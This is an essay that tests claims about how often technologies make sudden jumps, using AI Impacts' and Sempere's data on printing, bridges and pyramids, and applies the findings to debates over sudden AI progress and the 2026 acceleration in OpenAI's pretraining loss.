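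Averaging across trends gives a short trend as much weight as a long one. If one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one jump in 10,000 years, their rates are 1 percent and 0.01 percent, and the average is about 0.5 percent. Pooling the years gives two jumps in 10,100 years, or 0.02 percent. AI Impacts also pooled the years in its data and, coincidentally, got 0.02 percent. Its figure seems to include all 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, spread over some 400,000 years. About 350,000 of those years belong to one trend, the greatest height reached by a man-made object, whose first entry dates from the Stone Age. AI Impacts warns that the pooled figure depends heavily on thousands of early years with poor data.

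A rate per record avoids some of this trouble, because centuries without data don't count. By that measure, 1.4 percent of new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large, robust discontinuities. AI Impacts had earlier described discontinuities of more than about ten years as rare. Grace wrote in 2020 that they now looked more common than she had thought, though still not that common, partly because the researchers had found many where they weren't particularly looking for them.

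### Was there an age without big jumps?

Sempere's inference that discontinuities were once uncommon relies on the long gap between printing and petroleum. Part of that gap comes from which technologies are on the list. Of the fifty, 28 first appeared after 1450 and 20 after 1750. Six of the twelve with a big discontinuity, including radar and PCR, had not even been conceived before the nineteenth century, so they could not have had one in the Middle Ages.

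To allow for this, we can count technology-years in each period, where each technology adds one for every year it existed until its first big jump. The second row of the table leaves out technologies that had hardly got beyond ideas, experiments or isolated devices before 1750, such as aviation, submarines and steam engines. People were already using the remaining fourteen around the year 1000, including glass, paper, printing and wind power.

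| Technologies | Big first jumps, 1000–1750 | Big first jumps, 1750–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All fifty | 1 in about 16,900 technology-years | 11 in about 9,500 |
| Fourteen in use by about 1000 | 1 in about 10,200 | 2 in about 3,200 |

For the whole list, the difference is too big to be chance. If the rate of jumps had been the same in both periods, the probability that so few of the twelve would fall before 1750 would be only about one in ten thousand. So the age of the technologies does not explain the gap by itself, and Sempere's inference passes this test.

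The evidence for a change in rate is much weaker among the fourteen old technologies. Only three of them had a big jump: printing before 1750, and petroleum and rockets afterwards. If the rate had never changed, a split at least this uneven would come up about one time in seven. Choosing the fourteen takes some judgement, but adding or removing one or two would not turn three jumps into strong evidence. The contrast in the whole list comes mainly from modern inventions such as radar, most of which had their big jump within a century of first being mentioned. This is little evidence of how suddenly people improved glass or paper in 1200.

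The fourteen old technologies could also have had jumps that Sempere missed. In his note on wind power, he mentions a bias against old technologies with unclear descriptions, especially non-European ones. The Wikipedia article on ceramics gives dates for the great styles of pottery but not the price of a pot in each century, whereas anyone can look up how Ford changed car production.

His notes do contain early candidates, which he rated as smaller or doubtful. He thought that paper might have jumped with Cai Lun, the Chinese official traditionally credited with inventing it around AD 105. He found no big discontinuity in the four centuries between printing and petroleum, but he considered the submarine that Cornelis Drebbel built in the seventeenth century a small one, and Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 a possible medium-sized one. He also wrote that the *tercios*, Spanish infantry formations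 of the sixteenth century, were "probably discontinuous", yet put bladed weapons among the technologies that probably had no discontinuity.

### Early jumps in the AI Impacts collection

The gap is even longer among the ten events that AI Impacts found to be both large and robust. The first is the Pyramid of Djoser, from around 2650 BC. The next two, the *Great Eastern* and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, came about 4,500 years later, in 1858. All nine events after Djoser fall between 1858 and 1987.

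If we include large discontinuities that are not robust, the AI Impacts data contain 29 events that produced a large discontinuity, and ten of them happened before 1800.

| Event | Date | Size in years | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser (height) | 2650 BC | about 9,000 | yes |
| Meidum Pyramid (height) | 2610 BC | about 1,000 | no |
| Western European book output | 900 | about 160 | no |
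| Western European book output | 1200 | about 135 | no |
| Chakzam Bridge, Tibet (span) | 1430 | 2,230 | no |
| Columbus's second voyage (speed across the Atlantic) | 1493 | 1,465 | no |
| Book output after the press | 1500 | 180 | no |
| Book output after the press | 1550 | about 140 | no |
| Beauvais Cathedral (height) | 1569 | 138 | no |
| Balloon (altitude) | 1784 | 1,032 | no |

Only one of the ten early events was robust, compared with nine of the nineteen later ones. Requiring a clear earlier trend therefore removes most of the early cases, and this is a large part of why robust discontinuities seem to begin in the nineteenth century.

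The Chakzam Bridge, which opened twenty years before Gutenberg started his business, shows why a jump can be enormous and still not count as robust. The longest known span grew from 105 feet in 27 BC to 236 feet in 1377, a little over a foot every eleven years. The Chakzam Bridge spanned 449 feet. At the earlier rate, the extra 213 feet would have taken 2,283 years. It took 53, so the bridge came 2,230 years ahead of that trend.

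AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports that this bridge remained a discontinuity under every alternative linear trend the researchers tried. They did not count it as robust, because the data were sparse and nobody can be sure which other long bridges existed at the time. A single forgotten bridge of 400 feet in the thirteenth century would remove most of the jump.

The Pyramid of Djoser passed the same test with even less data. The earlier trend has only two points, a 5-metre structure from around 10,000 BC and a 13-metre one from around 4000 BC. Assuming exponential growth, the rise from 13 to 62.5 metres equals about 9,900 years of progress. It took about 1,350 years, so the discontinuity is roughly 8,500 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 9,000.

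AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* notes that its early records are presumably incomplete, but argues that the big early jumps probably don't depend on exactly which earlier structures it lists. That seems right for Djoser. Grace had doubts about the 13-metre record, the Anu Ziggurat in Mesopotamia, because it supported a temple that looked about as tall again. If the true record was 26 metres, the discontinuity shrinks to about 1,800 years but is still very large. Grace requires a bigger jump to count as robust when the trend is less clear, and Djoser was big enough. An early event therefore has to be far more extreme than a modern one to get onto the list. The sixfold rise in the number of books did not qualify, although it was a larger factor than the increase in height at Djoser.

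Including the weaker cases has its own problems. The tallest structure standing in 1549 was 151 metres high, and the spire of Beauvais Cathedral, completed in 1569, reached 153. That two-metre gain counts as a 138-year discontinuity because the record had grown so slowly over the previous eleven thousand years. People had already built something taller, the spire of Lincoln Cathedral, but it had collapsed. Columbus's second crossing was nearly twice as fast as his first, but the only earlier crossing in the data is from around the year 1000, and nobody had been trying to set a record.

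Besides hiding some early jumps, missing records can make it look as if others happened when they didn't. AI Impacts calculated discontinuities of more than a thousand years for two little-known cotton gins of 1747 and 1788, but thinks these could easily come from ignorance of earlier machines. The count of ten could therefore be too low or too high.

Slow trends should make large discontinuities easier to find in early history, but AI Impacts found just one robust case before 1800. Sudden advances may really have been rarer then. Grace suggests that the concentration after 1800 may be related to faster progress generally. But she noticed that robust discontinuities have not obviously become more frequent since 1800, and that seven of the nine since 1900 came by 1960. If faster progress were the main cause, we would expect more of them in recent decades, unless faster progress also makes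 a hundred-year jump harder to achieve.

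## What printing has been used to argue about AI

Sempere studied fifty technologies, not including AI, in order to forecast AI. In 2020 he started from his estimate that a technology has a roughly 10 percent chance of ever having a large and robust discontinuity. He raised this to about 30 percent for AI, with a chance of perhaps 2 percent a year if AI is one of the technologies that have one. He admitted that he had not done this in a principled way and that more thought might change the numbers substantially. A year later he defended his rates for technology in general, but he doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate for AI.

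Together the two numbers give 0.6 percent a year, six times his rate for a technology about which nothing else is known. Such a forecast takes a long time to test. By his figures, the chance of a jump in the six years to 2026 was only about 3 percent, and six years without one should lower the 30 percent to about 28.

### GPT-3 and the hundred-year threshold

Sempere's one specific reason for going above 10 percent was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. A reader objected that OpenAI had simply built a bigger model to see whether a known relationship between size and performance would hold, which it did. Sempere replied that OpenAI had spent more money and built a much larger model sooner than he would have expected.

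AI Impacts' method can settle part of this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The previous record, set by Microsoft four months earlier, was 17 billion, and a year before that the comparable figure was 1.5 billion. At that pace, the rise to 175 billion would have taken just under a year. It took four months, so GPT-3 was about seven or eight months ahead of the trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires before it counts a jump.

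The reader also considered an extreme case in which a secret government project had spent a trillion dollars on AI, when the largest known projects cost about a hundred million. At the rate computing power for the largest models was then growing, that would have been slightly less than four years of progress. A hundred years of progress would have required an increase of more than a hundred powers of ten. So the 30 percent must refer to some measure of AI that had been improving slowly, rather than to spending or computing power, and Sempere did not name that measure.

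One of the AI Impacts researchers thought AI might be better compared with the broad fields in Sempere's list, such as robotics, in which a jump somewhere is fairly likely. On that view, the three-in-seven rate that AI Impacts found among the promising cases would be about right for AI. But the researcher doubted that it was useful to ask whether a jump would happen somewhere in AI, since a jump in diagnosing cancer seems harmless, unlike one in predicting geopolitics.

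### A jump somewhere, or a jump at a given moment

Sempere brought his sample into a debate about AI in 2021. *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021) records several days of discussion among nine people who work on or fund AI safety. Paul Christiano expected AI to improve through many small steps, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a sudden leap was quite possible. Participants kept mentioning a 5 percent chance of a discontinuity, and Sempere commented that his base rate was much higher.

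Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had taken part in the discussion, replied that 24 percent was a reasonable probability for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history. But the debate was specifically about a discontinuity around the time AI first reaches roughly human-level intelligence. A forecaster can accept 24 percent for the whole history and still give a discontinuity at that time a probability of 5 percent or less.

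Sempere's own figures support Shah's point here. If there is a 30 percent chance that AI can jump, and a 2 percent chance each year that it does so if it can, the chance of a jump in the first five years is only about 3 percent. Printing is a starker example. By Sempere's dates, its big discontinuity came after 2,450 years, so a forecaster who predicted no jump in every decade would have been wrong once in 245 tries.

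The argument fails if jumps are especially likely near human level. Shah's impression was that Yudkowsky held something like this view, and saw general intelligence as being as different from current AI as nuclear fission was from chemical explosives. Shah was unconvinced, and suspected that this was their real disagreement. He could see nothing in AI that ought to cause a jump. But he thought people could have predicted the jumps from nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he allowed that this might be hindsight.

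The jump under debate was also much larger than those in Sempere's list. In the discussion's analogy, the first bomb able to destroy a city would also destroy the Earth. Even on generous assumptions, the press put European book output only about three times above its earlier trend by 1500, so it is a poor precedent for a jump as large as the one under debate.

### Was printing neglected?

Shah went through Sempere's twelve big discontinuities and accepted printing as a real one, relying on AI Impacts' data. He thought it happened partly because hardly anyone was trying to improve the copying of books. Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year, which he estimated took about 25,000 person-years of labour, and they presumably put far less work into finding a better method. But AI was a sixty-year-old field that had already received a great deal of effort, so researchers should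 already have found most of the easy gains.

His labour figure is probably too high. It is based on half a year of work per manuscript, in which a scribe working at Clark's 3,000 words a day would have written nearly 400,000 words. Most books were much shorter. If the average was 100,000 words, the copying took about 6,400 person-years annually.

That correction weakens the argument only slightly, because so little effort went into replacing scribes. The known investors were a few partners in Strasbourg in the 1430s and Johann Fust in Mainz. There is firm evidence of only one rival, a goldsmith from Prague named Procopius Waldvogel, who taught pupils in Avignon in the mid-1440s a method of "artificial writing" with metal letters. No book that he printed is known. If twenty people had worked full time on printing for the fifteen years from the Strasbourg experiments to the Gutenberg Bible,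 which is surely a generous estimate, they would have worked 300 person-years. Scribes would have worked at least 96,000 in the same period.

Christiano expected smooth progress because valuable things usually take a lot of work to make, and because more people work on things with larger rewards. Printing fits the first reason well. Gutenberg took about fifteen years to produce a major book, and printers across Europe took nearly twenty more to have much effect on the number of books.

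Printing fits the second badly. Copying was a substantial trade and demand had nearly doubled in twenty years, yet only a handful of people were looking for a replacement. Perhaps the reward had grown too recently for others to notice, since cheap paper had only lately made it worthwhile to save a scribe's labour, and inventors had little protection except secrecy. If so, the neglect was partly a result of prices, and a line of AI research could be neglected in the same way when it suddenly becomes valuable.

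One commenter in the 2021 discussion thought such a gap already existed. He guessed that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, was far less mature than the methods used to train models to predict text, so small groups could still make large advances in it. Shah treats AI as a single field that already receives a lot of effort, but that effort may be unevenly spread.

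Heavy effort also does not always find the easy gains. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes in deep learning "a long history of simple insights being missed for years". He expects that AI systems might find many of them at once, conceivably as soon as 2027. That forecast is speculative, but his description of the past comes from experience in the field, and it counts against the idea that a crowded field soon uses up its simple ideas.

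Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions AI Impacts had not answered. Her figures give Shah some support. Trends in individual features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. People often have little reason to push a single feature to its limit until someone like the designer of the *Great Eastern* decides to. But total book production is one of the other trends, and nuclear weapons were a huge discontinuity that came out of one of the most expensive research projects in history.

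She also describes how jumps can occur in a field that is getting plenty of attention. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range after 1903, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold at once. Anyone following both trends could have predicted this. The jump didn't require neglect or a secret insight, because it happened when range passed the threshold that had kept faster planes from improving the record.

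### Faster growth after the jump

Grace's most important observation for AI is that sharp changes in growth rate came with a discontinuity in 14 of 15 trends. She suggests that a discontinuity is therefore a reason to expect more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Her other figures give the reverse proportion, which is the one a forecaster needs. About 20 of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of some kind. At least 14 of those 20 also had a sharp change in growth rate, compared with at most one of the remaining 18. The association is strong, although the method of measurement may account for part of it.

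The association is also between trends rather than events, and some trends had many discontinuities. European book output had large ones in 900 and 1200, but neither started a lasting period of faster growth. So a single jump is a weaker sign of acceleration than "14 out of 15" suggests.

For printing, Grace considers the faster growth a clearer effect than any jump. It could also matter more, because faster growth can eventually overtake a one-time jump. Suppose a measure doubles every 104 years, as book output did before the press, jumps 3.3-fold, and then returns to its old pace. It reaches about 6.4 times its starting level after one century and 12.5 times after two. If the measure instead doubles every 43 years, as AI Impacts found after the press, and never jumps, it reaches about 5 times its starting level after one century and 25 times after two.

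Book output jumped and then kept growing fast, and most of its gain over the medieval trend came after the period in which AI Impacts measured the first jump. The fast growth later faded, so an observer in 1500 who expected it to continue would have been right for about a century and wrong afterwards.

Some people now use this history to argue that AI will transform society very quickly. A recent online essay treats the European Renaissance as an earlier intelligence explosion, in which whole societies became better at sharing and building on knowledge. The essay compresses 1340 to 2020 into five "years" to convey how life might feel if AI brought a century of change every year or so. At the end of the first "year", Gutenberg prints his Bible and goes bankrupt, and scholars keep copying by hand. The main change comes in the second, when printers in Venice send books out with ship captains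 and others trade them at the Frankfurt fair.

The essay explains well why the invention mattered less at first than the trade that grew around it, and its sequence agrees with the evidence on output and prices. As an argument about AI, however, it assumes what it needs to show. At the pace the essay assumes, the twenty years between Gutenberg's start in business and the boom of the 1470s would take less than two months, but nothing about printing shows that an equivalent delay for AI would be so short. Printers had to raise money, train workers and find readers, and a faster inventor would not necessarily have sped up any of these.

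### A change of rate in 2026

AI now has its own measured change in growth rate. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, measured on the company's own computer code.

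METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 of these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to them, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

By AI Impacts' definition, this is not yet a discontinuity large enough to count. Nine months of progress at the new rate equal about 5.3 years at the old one, which puts loss about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. Loss would have to keep falling at the new rate until about October 2027 to be ten years ahead. It could never be a hundred years ahead on a linear trend, because loss can't go below zero and was around 0.9 at the break, or about 41 years of progress at the old rate. A researcher who looked only for large discontinuities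 would therefore miss this change, even if it turned out to be important.

The sevenfold figure also depends on the baseline, as the verdict on English book prices does. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, and OpenAI released them no more than about a year apart. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The slow rate before 2026 mostly reflects that flat period. If loss had kept falling by 0.08 a year after GPT-4, it would have reached 0.76 in under two years. OpenAI's models took more than three, so by this baseline the company was catching up to its earlier trend. That baseline has only two points, though, and there is no good reason to expect loss to fall at a constant rate.

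gw (2026) gives an explanation of this kind in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 a new model brought together the results of two years of research. The company then trained larger models on computing power it already had. gw thinks other explanations need to improve on this one, but does not claim to be certain of it. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Sempere had noted that his probabilities might hold only while humans were doing the research.

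The measurements have some of the same problems as historical book prices. Models split text into pieces before predicting it, and OpenAI changed how it did so between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but can't rule out. Microsoft's head of AI suggested measuring loss per byte of text when comparing companies. Buringh similarly compared manuscripts of different lengths by their price per thousand characters.

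Loss also leaves out a great deal of progress. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's loss figures with an index of what the models can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but scored only 137.

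Anyone who followed only loss from 2023 to 2025 would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI. Similarly, someone who counted only Europe's books between 1455 and 1470 would hardly have noticed the press, although the labour needed for each copy had already fallen. Measures of what AI models can do also differ from one another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on three measures accelerated around the time that companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering. Progress on a fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks, followed a single straight line throughout. Models got only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that progress stayed steady because developers had not been training for those conditions.
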